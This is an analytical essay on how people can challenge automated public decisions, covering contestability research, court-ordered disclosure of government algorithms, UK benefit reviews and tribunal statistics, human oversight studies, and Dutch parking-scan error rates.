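Three papers from 2026 argue that explanations are not enough, but they differ over what else people should get. A simplified version of Ruth's case shows how they differ. She earns £800 a month, but the tax record lists £1,500, so the department cuts her benefit.

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies the ways a challenge can fail. A person may receive no reasons, or reasons without the evidence to check them. Someone who has evidence may have nowhere to take it, or may face reviewers who follow no clear standards. A person may also win and see nothing corrected. Stewart argues that regulation and research concentrate on missing reasons and neglect the other failures, above all the lack of evidence.

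Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions by companies and public bodies between 2012 and 2025. In the cases that had ended, 101 of the 109 people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 who obtained none. Among those with evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference, and 94% succeeded whether they had a detailed explanation or none.

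These figures are limited evidence that access helps people win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong, so the strength of a case could explain both the access and the win. Stewart acknowledges this and does not claim that access causes success. One researcher coded all the cases, and three described in the text as defeats despite access are listed elsewhere in the paper as having had no access. The collection may also miss administrative appeals, which most benefit claimants would use. It is decent evidence that people rarely win in court against a system they cannot examine, but it is little help in estimating Ruth's chances at a tribunal.

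Stewart proposes a right to test the system. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the software version that made the decision. The person could then submit up to 50 altered inputs and see whether the result changed. If it changed because of something that should not matter, such as a name, the person would have grounds for appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

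This would do little for Ruth. If she replaces £1,500 with £800, her benefit comes back, but that is how a means-tested benefit is supposed to work. The test shows that the figure mattered, but not which figure is correct. Another part of Stewart's proposal, which would let people verify the inputs, would help her because she would see the £1,500 and know at once that it was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the decision-maker's standards. In their account, an authority wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether a person will repay a loan or has cheated in an exam. It uses a model to estimate a probability, p̂(x̃), from the recorded facts about the person, x̃. It decides one way if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ and the other way if not. The decision can be wrong because the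 recorded facts x̃ differ from the true facts x, or because the estimate p̂ differs from the true probability p. Even if the facts and the estimate are correct, the decision can still be wrong because the person may be an exception.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods reveal only that a model errs on some case similar to the person's. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chances. That looks like a mistake, but the bank may still have been right to refuse this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people see the data used about them, run a limited number of "what-if" queries with other values, and submit evidence the model ignored.

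They would also tell people how much equally accurate models disagree about their case. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, and these can produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different results for the same person. If 70 out of 100 such models would flag a claimant and 30 would clear her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. The smaller share is a minimum estimate of the chance that a model picked at random from the set is wrong about her.

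Their approach suits Ruth well. If she can prove that she earns £800, and the department's rule pays people who earn that much, the department has to reverse the cut or reject its own rule. Measuring disagreement between models would not help her, because any sound model given the recorded income of £1,500 would wrongly cut her benefit. The mathematical result behind that measure assumes that the recorded facts are correct.

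*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability narrowly, as information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. It treats whether anyone should use the model at all as a separate question, about the whole population rather than one person's case. It also requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. Ruth's bank statements, which show £800 coming in each month, would probably be enough, because they raise a serious possibility of error even though they cannot rule out a second account.

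Huang and Grote are sceptical of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. Ruth might happen to read that her benefit would have continued if she had earned less than £1,000, and realise that the record must be wrong. But the software could just as truthfully report that the benefit would have continued if she had another child. Huang and Grote discuss a similar error, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, and conclude that the bank should ask the applicant whether its record is correct.

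The papers disagree mainly about how far the decision-maker and the person affected want the same thing. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both want the correct decision, though they acknowledge that many real settings are adversarial. Huang and Grote expect the decision-maker to have reasons to hide errors, and perhaps to choose explanations that suit it. Their assumption seems safer, because a welfare department that has promised savings records Ruth's debt as a gain, even if it isn't hostile to claimants. The choice of assumption also affects who should ask the questions. All three papers favour a limited number of queries, and Huang and Grote add case workers who would help people choose them.

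Most of this is unnecessary for an error like Ruth's. Before cutting anything, the department could show people the income figure, its source and the months it covers, and ask whether they recognise it. Queries and comparisons between models become useful when software combines dozens of facts into a risk score and a person cannot tell which one caused the harm.

### Who makes a challenge possible

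The three papers are mostly about information. Research with people who deal with public authorities suggests that another person is often just as important.

Karusala and colleagues studied two settings where algorithms played no part in the decisions. Near Chennai in southern India, they interviewed 20 applicants for free land deeds from Irula communities, an Indigenous group, along with two coordinators and a lawyer working with a local charity, and six officials. In two cities near Boston, they interviewed six people who were seeking or trying to keep housing help, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff.

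In both places, intermediaries did much of what a challenge required. The Indian coordinators told families to copy their applications, and had officials sign and date the copy at each follow-up so nobody could claim the papers had never arrived. Near Boston, lawyers could win extra time after a missed deadline. They also knew which facts amounted to a legal defence, such as a disability that the authority had to accommodate. A tenant without a lawyer might just apologise and promise that it would not happen again.

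The reasons and evidence for a decision need not reach the resident directly, as long as they reach someone who will act for them. One applicant near Boston was refused priority status by the housing authority, then appealed and won with the help of a case manager who understood the refusal. Asked later, the applicant said she still did not understand it herself. She had not wanted to appeal because, as an immigrant, she did not want to cause trouble, and she said she would not do it again. The researchers found many of their participants through charities, lawyers and case managers, which probably makes such help look more common than it is.

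People facing an algorithm seem to want similar support. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people with varying knowledge of AI who had rented out their homes to short-term guests. The researchers asked them to imagine that a system planned by the city of Amsterdam had singled them out. When someone reported an address, the system would calculate the probability of an illegal holiday rental there.

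The participants wanted to understand the decision and learn what they could do about it. They also wanted to discuss it with officials and outside advisers, to get support from the authority and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible. Amsterdam never put the system into use, so the participants were responding to an imagined accusation. People with a home to let may also find it easier to pay for advice than benefit claimants do.

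In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) instead designed an interface to help advisers understand and challenge a welfare fraud detection system. Working with social counsellors, they analysed what the counsellors needed to know, turned those needs into requirements, and built and evaluated first rough and then detailed versions.

The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the system's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to the effect on clients. Explanations could help them find grounds for a challenge and discuss the case with the client, but human intervention remained crucial. Designing for counsellors makes sense because someone who has seen fifty fraud flags can recognise a faulty one much sooner than someone seeing their first. It doesn't follow that more clients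 would win with such a tool.

### What courts have made authorities disclose

When an authority refuses to show how its software works, residents usually have to go to court. Idaho at first called its budget formula a trade secret. It later offered to show the formula to 12 residents if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused (Associated Press, 2016). Their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, described unexplained cuts of up to 42%.

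The parties then agreed on an unusually broad order. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction* of March 2012 allowed anyone in the programme to request the spreadsheets used to calculate their budget, their past assessments and their whole case file. They could also request every version of the budget tool, its training materials and the studies behind it. The public could obtain the tool and its documentation, but not anyone's personal file.

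The residents' lawyers challenged the tool using facts that a resident could not have discovered from her own figures alone. The state had started with the records of 3,512 people, but so many contained errors or gaps that the software could use only 733. One record showed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked how many. While the state still allowed a person to reconsider the tool's figure, 62% of budgets went up after reconsideration.

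A 2016 settlement froze existing budgets while the state built a new tool. It also provided for clearer notices, free training on appeals and a way to find a representative, Courthouse News reported. But a new assessment tool brought secrecy back, because its publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the manual, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the residents. In 2023 a judge told the parties to plan for conditional disclosure of the manual. Failing that, they could agree to give residents independent assessors who had access to it and could testify for them, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The state had agreed to finish the new budget system by 2020 but had still not done so in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*.

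In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged the district's use of SAS software to score them by their pupils' test results. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets, so teachers could not check their scores. Their expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' results.

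The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial without ordering SAS to publish anything. He reasoned that if a public body makes such decisions with a secret algorithm, the remedy is to end the policy while leaving the algorithm secret. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. This is a good answer to a supplier's claim of confidentiality, because it protects the secret but stops the authority from relying on it.

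In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, government software that electricity companies use to check whether households qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the code after finding that the program wrongly refused some eligible people. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts accepted its refusal. The Supreme Court held that the public has a strong interest in checking software that decides on social rights.

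Civio won under Spain's transparency law, so it did not have to be a refused applicant. With the code, specialists can look for a faulty rule that affects thousands of households. A household refused because of a wrong income figure would still need its own data, which the code does not contain.

### Secrecy, security and gaming

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for a public authority to withhold information when it owns the software, as the Spanish government did. It is stronger when a private company has invested in the product, but an authority chooses its suppliers and can make disclosure a condition of the contract. EU law already requires a regulator or court to weigh such claims case by case.

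Security deserves more weight. The Spanish government argued that publishing the code could help attackers get into a system that handles sensitive personal data. The Supreme Court replied that openness also encourages authorities to build secure software and lets outsiders find faults. That is generally true, but not for every old system with known weaknesses. Huang and Grote warn that repeated queries could also let someone reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information, so they would limit the number of queries.

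The most serious objection, at least in welfare fraud, is that people will game the system by learning exactly what raises a risk score and avoiding it. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model, and that testers in the United States have sent matched applicants to landlords since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. The comparison is not very reassuring, because those testers were looking for discrimination by landlords, who had no fraud model to protect. Stewart accepts that fraud detection is different and would let only licensed representatives examine such systems. Organisations could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the live one, so Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests.

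None of these objections justifies withholding a person's own record. Telling Ruth the employer's name and the months in question would not help a fraudster, because a claimant who really had held the second job would already know both.

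## Who reviews an objection, and how independent the review is

Suppose the firm writes back to Ruth Dobbs and confirms that she has never worked there. Whether the letter restores her benefit depends on who reviews her objection, which goes first to the department that stopped her payments.

### From the same office to the ombudsman

In the simplest kind of review, the official who made the decision, or a colleague in the same office, looks at it again. This is quick and catches slips such as an unopened letter. The reviewer can usually change the whole decision, but works from the same file and tax record and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Where a contractor issues fines, its staff may also answer the objections, which is a bad arrangement if the contract pays more for fines that are upheld.

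Larger authorities often have a separate unit for objections. In *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration*, a discussion that began in 2017 on rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers, one adviser said that the original decision-maker at the Department for Work and Pensions looked again at the case, which went to a special unit if nothing changed. Staff in such a unit don't have to defend their own decision, but they share the first official's employer, guidance and databases. The department says that its reviewers consider all the evidence afresh, including anything new from the claimant, according to The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%*. Asking for a review carries some risk, because reviewers can also reduce an award. A claimant who has no benefit while the unit works through its backlog also loses money, though the delay costs the department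 very little.

The First-tier Tribunal is the first reviewer outside the authority. It sees the department's papers and whatever Ruth sends, and can question her in person before it makes its own decision. Benefit appeals are free, but immigration appeals carry a fee. Of the immigration appeals that ended between April and June 2026, 17% ended because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier, according to the British government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

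The department can still affect who reaches the tribunal, because a claimant normally needs its answer to a mandatory reconsideration request before appealing. In the Upper Tribunal's *R(CJ) and SG v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2017), two claimants with mental health problems had asked for reconsideration late. The department refused to change its decisions and argued that they therefore had no right of appeal. Both refusals of benefit later turned out to be wrong. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, held that anyone who asks for reconsideration within 13 months of the decision can then appeal. Garden Court North Chambers' *Late Mandatory Reconsideration Scheme ruled unlawful* reports that the department would otherwise have become the "gatekeeper" to the tribunal.

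The problem still sometimes occurs. In *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), the department declined to issue a man a reconsideration notice because his dispute involved a "policy issue". The First-tier Tribunal then threw out his appeal because he had no notice, and he had to win a second appeal, at the Upper Tribunal, to overturn that decision.

The next reviewers are the courts, which mostly decide whether the authority acted lawfully. If it did not, the judge will usually cancel the decision and send it back for the authority to make again. A court can also strike down a rule that affects thousands of people. But few claimants can pay a lawyer or risk having to pay the government's costs. The 2017 case depended partly on whether a court could adequately replace the tribunal. According to New Law Journal, the Upper Tribunal observed that nobody had managed to bring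 a judicial review after any of the 1,544,805 reconsideration decisions since 2013.

An ombudsman investigates bad administration, such as long delays, wrong advice or lost papers. Ombudsmen can read internal files that claimants never see and look for the same failure in other cases. They generally recommend an apology, a payment or a change of procedure, but cannot replace the decision. They normally expect people to use their appeal rights first. For someone like Ruth, an ombudsman is more useful for finding out why the department ignored her letter for months than for getting her benefit back.

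### Paying before being heard

Unless a challenge suspends the decision, the authority acts on its own version of the facts until someone rules on the challenge. Some Dutch municipalities, for example, demand payment of a parking charge while still considering an objection to it. A driver can probably find the money. But a claimant who loses £100 a week and waits 37 weeks for a tribunal will be £3,700 short by the time she wins, and if she has been evicted in the meantime, receiving the arrears won't reverse that.

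The delay also affects who continues with an objection, because people who run out of money have more reason to accept a repayment plan for a debt they don't owe.

In October 2018 the department decided that Mr Connor, a British claimant, no longer qualified for Employment and Support Allowance. It received his request for reconsideration on 1 November and did not decide it until March 2019 (High Court, 2020). Some claimants could receive the allowance while an appeal was pending, but nobody could receive it during a reconsideration. Connor could not appeal until the reconsideration was over, so the delay extended the time during which the department did not have to pay him.

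The court held in July 2020 that the rule disproportionately interfered with the right of access to a court for claimants who would be paid during an appeal. CPAG's *ESA pending appeal without mandatory reconsideration* explains that these claimants should be able to get their payments straight away. The department did not appeal against the judgment and agreed to let them go directly to the tribunal, according to a parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. When an MP asked how many people had lost payments while waiting for a reconsideration, the department replied that it was not withholding anything, because the law gave no entitlement during that period. The reply was legally correct, but the problem was that the law left claimants without these payments while they waited.

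According to Benefits and Work's *Mandatory reconsiderations ruled unlawful for ESA*, the ruling does not cover other benefits, such as Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. It would not help Ruth, whose benefit depends on her earnings.

Authorities have real reasons to resist suspending a decision while an objection is reviewed. Some people would object only to put off paying, and an authority may never recover benefits it paid to someone whose objection then fails. As a compromise, objections under German law suspend most administrative decisions but not demands for taxes and other public charges. Suspension also doesn't help people whose first claim is refused, since they have no earlier payment to keep. The arguments against suspension seem weakest where the money covers food and rent and no official has properly checked the decision, because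 the claimant then goes without essentials while the authority may be wrong.

### Whether human reviewers correct software

Many laws rely on human reviewers to correct for bad software. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. Green wanted agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

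His worry about respectability has some support. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a system like the one Amsterdam had planned for holiday rentals. Participants rated the decision-makers as more able and more benevolent when an official worked with the software than when the software decided alone. But they were judging a description, so they might have given the same ratings even if the official approved everything.

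The evidence on whether people correct software has become more mixed since Green wrote. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes a discouraging experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 study of college admissions, cites earlier work in which human monitors meant to catch inaccurate recommendations were less likely to step in on the least accurate ones.

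Other experiments have found a fairly small automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from AI. The advice led them to change their answer about whether the proportion was above 25% in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, so automation bias affected about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

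The effort needed to correct a decision also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Many offices accidentally create the same situation by requiring one click to confirm a decision but a page of reasons to change it.

Experts doing their own jobs may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when participants were specialists working on realistic tasks. Many of the other studies used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Benefits officers are specialists, but those with long queues and clearance targets have some of the same reasons to rush.

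Research on American courts suggests a different problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies of judges who use risk scores, finds that judges often override the scores and show little sign of relying on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, but having the tool did not significantly change the error rate. That trial involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

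Overriding an algorithm can also make a decision worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Most of the weaker judges' overrides were no better than random. According to *Man and machine*, the better judges paid attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicted very little. The study covered only 62 judges, but it suggests that what a reviewer knows and notices matters more than how often they disagree with the algorithm.

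The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in the United States. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reports of mistreatment to investigate. For some families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted from past records whether a child would end up in foster care. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone. That estimate is less certain because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm alone made the decisions.

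The social workers had several advantages that reviewers of objections often lack. They knew about the new allegation, which the score did not take into account. They could ignore the score, and they discussed each family in a group of about five. The trial concerned first decisions, and predicting harm to a child is different from finding out whether Ruth had a second job. Even so, the trial gives a reasonable idea of what a real review requires.

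Above all, a reviewer needs information that the system lacked, and the British disability benefit offers some evidence that this helps. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions began contacting claimants during reconsiderations to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December, according to the department's statistics, *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Other things may have changed that year, and the share has since fallen back to 26%. But a phone call costs little, and in Ruth's case one call to the firm would have settled the matter.

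A reviewer also needs authority to depart from the system's output, and formal permission is not enough if using it harms the reviewer's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that officials be able to override a system without being penalised under a throughput target, and that their training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. Finally, the reviewer needs time, because three minutes is too short to check much in a file. Green, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, says that human overseers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

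### The 80% measure in British benefit reviews

In response to a 2017 freedom of information request, the Department for Work and Pensions said it monitored mandatory reconsiderations using two "key measures". Staff should clear 90% of reconsiderations within the target time, and "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". In the year to March 2017 the department cleared 70.2% in time, missing the measure that helped claimants, and upheld 87.5% of decisions, exceeding the one that appeared to count against them.

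Sir Henry Brooke, a retired judge, wrote that the second measure appeared to be "an absolutely outrageous interference by the executive with the rule of law". If reviewers had to uphold four decisions in five, they could not be judging each case on its merits. Brooke later added a note saying that the department seemed not to have meant what it said.

The department said the figure measured the quality of first decisions. It reasoned that if officials got most decisions right, reviewers should not need to change many, and a low figure would show where staff needed training. In its second answer, reproduced in the rightsnet discussion, the department said reviewers had no target for how many decisions to uphold. A minister told Parliament in October 2017 that the department did not give the indicator to first decision-makers or reviewers, according to Streetguide's *Department for Work and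 Pensions* (2017). That December another minister said there had never been a target, but that the department would check quality in other ways because the figure had caused anxiety and confusion (UK Parliament). The department had stopped using the measure by January 2018.

Some advisers on rightsnet found this plausible. They pointed to the phrase "original decisions" and argued that a crude quota for reviewers would have given managers no useful information. Others replied that the first answer had plainly listed the figure as a measure of reconsideration performance, and that the department had changed its explanation within weeks. The Work and Pensions Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the department, had pressed for change. Its chair, Frank Field, welcomed the end of the "target" as a victory for claimants.

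The evidence does not show that anyone told reviewers to reject 80% of requests. A senior official told MPs in 2015 that reviewers upheld about 85% of decisions on reconsideration, and an 80% pass mark, slightly below that rate, looks more like a quality threshold than a quota. If reviewers never saw the 80% figure, it could not have influenced them directly, although their managers might still have known it.

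But the measure was a poor one even on the department's own account. Suppose claimants challenge 1,000 decisions and 300 are wrong. A careful unit that finds all 300 upholds 70% and fails, while a careless unit that finds only 100 upholds 90% and passes. A high figure can therefore result from either good first decisions or bad reviews, and a manager who wanted to raise it would find it easier to discourage reviewers from overturning decisions than to retrain the staff who made them. The department could have learned more by having independent people check a sample of the reviews.

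Between April and October 2017, 81.9% of decisions were upheld, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament. The publicity, a different mix of benefits or better evidence from claimants could explain the fall from 87.5%.

The affair is also weak evidence about automation, because officials made most of these decisions. The figures exclude PIP, which involves an assessment of each claimant. The affair does illustrate a difficulty with internal review: the authority that made the mistake also decides how to count it, whether or not the decision was automated.

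### What the tribunal figures mean

People who challenge a British benefit decision now face long queues. In October 2026 the department had 88,500 outstanding reconsiderations for Universal Credit, 71,000 for PIP and 12,300 for the children's disability benefit, according to a UK parliamentary answer. Some reconsiderations have become faster. The typical one for a new PIP claim took 43 days in April 2026, 36 fewer than in the previous quarter.

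The tribunal's backlog is growing. Between April and June 2026, the tribunal received 46,000 social security and child support appeals, 55% more than in the same months of 2025, and closed 31,000, leaving 129,000 open at the end of June. The cases closed in those months had taken 37 weeks on average. The average was 18 weeks at the start of 2013, according to *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute.

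The tribunal changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the cases it cleared at a hearing that quarter. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* gives figures of 67% for PIP and 45% for Universal Credit. These figures cover only cases that reached a hearing, so they don't show that most of the department's decisions are wrong, though campaigners sometimes read them that way.

The PIP statistics show why, because they follow decisions from the first assessment onwards. Officials made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of 20% of them and appealed against 7%. The tribunal overturned 65% of the decisions it heard, but the overturned decisions were only 3% of all initial decisions. More than half of the initial decisions had granted the benefit, so many claimants had little reason to object.

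The 3% figure leaves out the 16% of completed reconsiderations that changed an award and the 19% of appeals that the department conceded before a hearing. With those included, officials or judges later changed roughly 7% of initial decisions. Neither figure is the share of decisions that were wrong. Some of the changed decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, since claimants often supply more later, and nobody reviewed the decisions that people accepted.

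The people who appeal differ from those who don't, so a tribunal's overturn rate can't be applied to refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose an authority refuses 1,000 claims, 150 of them wrongly. One hundred people appeal, 60 of whom were wrongly refused, and the tribunal decides every case correctly, giving an overturn rate of 60%. Among the 900 people who did not appeal, 90 were wrongly refused, or 10%. Applying the tribunal's rate to them would give an estimate of 540 wrongful refusals, six times the actual number.

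The bias could also run the other way. A claimant with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, fail to find an adviser, or dread the hearing. If enough people like that drop out, those who appeal will have weaker cases than those who don't. An authority cannot tell from the tribunal's success rate which of these is happening. To find out, officials would have to review a random sample of unchallenged decisions with fresh evidence, as if each person had objected.

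## How many wrong decisions objections catch: Dutch parking fines

An overturn rate can still help estimate how many decisions are wrong if combined with the total number of decisions and assumptions about who objects. Some of the best material comes from the Netherlands, where municipalities use camera cars to check whether drivers have paid for parking.

The Dutch data protection authority studied these camera cars in *Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). In late 2024 it sent questions to ten municipalities, and the nine that used camera cars answered. They were two of the country's four largest cities, six other sizeable cities and one mid-sized municipality. The regulator also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. It kept the municipalities anonymous because it was studying the practice rather than investigating breaches.

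### From scan to fine

A Dutch parking fine is legally a tax bill. Municipalities tax parking in paid zones, and a driver who hasn't paid gets a bill for the missing tax plus costs, which national rules capped at €78.80 at the time. Municipalities are not allowed to profit from these bills. They enforce mainly to raise the payment rate, the share of parked cars whose drivers have paid or hold a permit.

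The payment rate also helps determine where the cameras go. Several municipalities use past fines to find areas where fewer people pay, such as busy shopping streets, and check them more often. People also load and unload a lot in shopping streets, so wrong fines there could lead to more scans and then more wrong fines. The regulator warns that planning routes this way could indirectly discriminate between neighbourhoods. Suppliers answer that their planning software also sets a minimum number of checks for every district.

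One supplier says its car can check 1,200 parked cars an hour. Software reads each number plate from a photo and looks it up in the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments. If it finds a match, it deletes the photos. If not, it sends the plate and the photos to the municipality or its contractor. An enforcement officer must then decide whether to issue a fine.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three forms of human check across nine municipalities. In four, an officer always decides from the photos at the office. In three, the officer can send a colleague to the street if the photos are unclear. In the other two, an officer always goes to the car before fining anyone. An annex to the study divides the municipalities differently, with five deciding remotely and four sending someone only in unclear cases, so the exact split is uncertain.

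The officer checking images in the office often sees the car's earlier fines, along with its registered colour and model, which help reveal a misread plate. The officer then clicks yes or no. Employers set no time limit, but the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 reported that officers get through dozens of images a minute, or a few seconds each at most.

An officer on foot can walk around the car, notice someone carrying boxes to it, or find a disabled parking card behind the windscreen. Photos from a passing car may show none of this. The card is made of paper and belongs to a person, so the register does not normally link it to a number plate. Since 2024 an app has let holders link their card to up to three plates, but they need a digital identity to use it. The regulator adds that automation bias can stop officers noticing how little the photos show. It gives no figure for how many flagged cars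 the officers clear, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the check works.

Six of the nine municipalities have contracted out the checks, the collection of fines and the handling of objections, but each fine is still legally the municipality's decision.

### How the regulator arrived at its national figures

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimates that Dutch camera cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, which lead to 3 to 5 million fines. Drivers file 500,000 to 750,000 objections, and municipalities uphold 300,000 to 450,000 of them. Roughly one fine in six or seven leads to an objection, and about 60% of objections succeed.

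The number of scans comes from published sources. To estimate the number of fines, the regulator started with the roughly 1.2 million that the municipalities in its study issued in 2024. It scaled this up by population to the 40 largest municipalities, assuming that these are mostly the ones that use camera cars, and allowed for an error of about 20%. The notes under its table are confusing, because one refers to figures from all nine municipalities and another to a figure from a single large city.

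Scaling by population has probably produced too high a total, because the largest cities fine people much more often and the study overrepresents them. It covers two of the four largest cities but only a small part of the rest. In those two, the number of fines in a year equalled 55% and 80% of the population, compared with 5% to about 40% in the five smaller cities with usable figures.

The totals could also be too low, because the regulator counted at least 40 municipalities with camera cars and more have started since. Apeldoorn, for example, gives February 2026 as its starting date in the national register of government algorithms (Algorithm Register, *Scan car*). The proportions are safer to use than the totals, because an error in scaling up would affect fines, objections and upheld objections in much the same way.

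### Estimating the errors that nobody corrects

The number of errors that objections correct depends on four things:

**Corrected errors = fines × share wrong × objection rate among the wrongly fined × their success rate**

A municipality knows how many fines it issued and, if it treats every upheld objection as a corrected error, the result on the left. It does not know how many fines were wrong, or how many of the wrongly fined drivers objected and won.

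At the middle of the regulator's ranges, there were 4 million fines and 375,000 upheld objections, or 9.4% of all fines. That would be the share of wrong fines only if every wrongly fined driver had objected and won. If half of them did, the share would be 375,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.5), or about 19%, and if four in five did, it would be about 12%.

| Wrongly fined drivers who object and win | Wrong fines a year | Share of all fines | Wrong fines left standing |
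|---|---|---|---|
| All | 375,000 | 9.4% | 0 |
| Four in five | 469,000 | 11.7% | 94,000 |
| Half | 750,000 | 18.8% | 375,000 |
| One in four | 1,500,000 | 37.5% | 1,125,000 |

The third row has four times as many uncorrected errors as the second, although municipalities would have the same records in both cases. At €78.80 each, the uncorrected fines would cost drivers about €7 million in the second row and €30 million in the third.

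It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Wrongly fined drivers have a better reason to object than other fined drivers, but many will decide that €80 isn't worth the trouble, or assume they made a mistake with the parking app. For half of them to win, at least half must object, which is more than three times the rate among all fined drivers. That is quite possible, but a lower rate is plausible too. The regulator says municipalities can find out only by investigating a sample of uncontested fines.

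Press reports made the estimate look firmer than it is. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reported 500,000 wrong fines a year, or 10%. In the study, 10% is roughly the share of fines that drivers contested successfully, and the regulator expects the share of wrong fines to be higher. DutchNews also reported that just 40% to 62% of motorists "stay the course" and get the fine annulled. This range more likely describes the success rate of people who object than that of everyone with a wrong fine, because the regulator has no direct information about people who don't object. It therefore probably doesn't supply the number missing from the formula.

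### Why 0.2% and 15% can describe the same fines

A supplier could truthfully say that camera cars hardly ever lead to a wrong fine, even when a large share of the fines are wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens illustrates this with an example based on average figures from the nine municipalities, in which 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, two objections and one upheld objection. The regulator then supposes that one other driver was wrongly fined but didn't object. Two of the 11 fines are then wrong, although only two of the 1,000 scans led to a wrong fine.

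The false positive rate is the share of drivers in good standing who nevertheless get a fine. Here it is two out of nearly 1,000, or 0.2%. With about 370 million scans a year, even this low rate produces some 750,000 wrong fines. The false discovery rate uses the same two errors but divides them by the number of fines:

**False discovery rate = wrong fines ÷ (wrong fines + correct fines)**

The regulator puts the share of fines that are wrong at 15%, although two out of 11 is 18%. The most likely explanation is that it combined two different estimates of how often a scan leads to a fine. Elsewhere it gives one fine per 75 scans, or 13.3 per 1,000, and two out of 13.3 is 15%. Rounding also affects the percentage. The national figures imply 1.2 upheld objections per 1,000 scans. If an equal number of wrong fines go uncontested, 2.4 out of 13.3 fines are wrong, or 18%.

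Both figures are estimates that rest mainly on the assumption that for every driver who objects successfully, another wrongly fined driver doesn't object. The assumption is reasonable for showing how the two rates differ, but it shouldn't be quoted as a finding about Dutch drivers.

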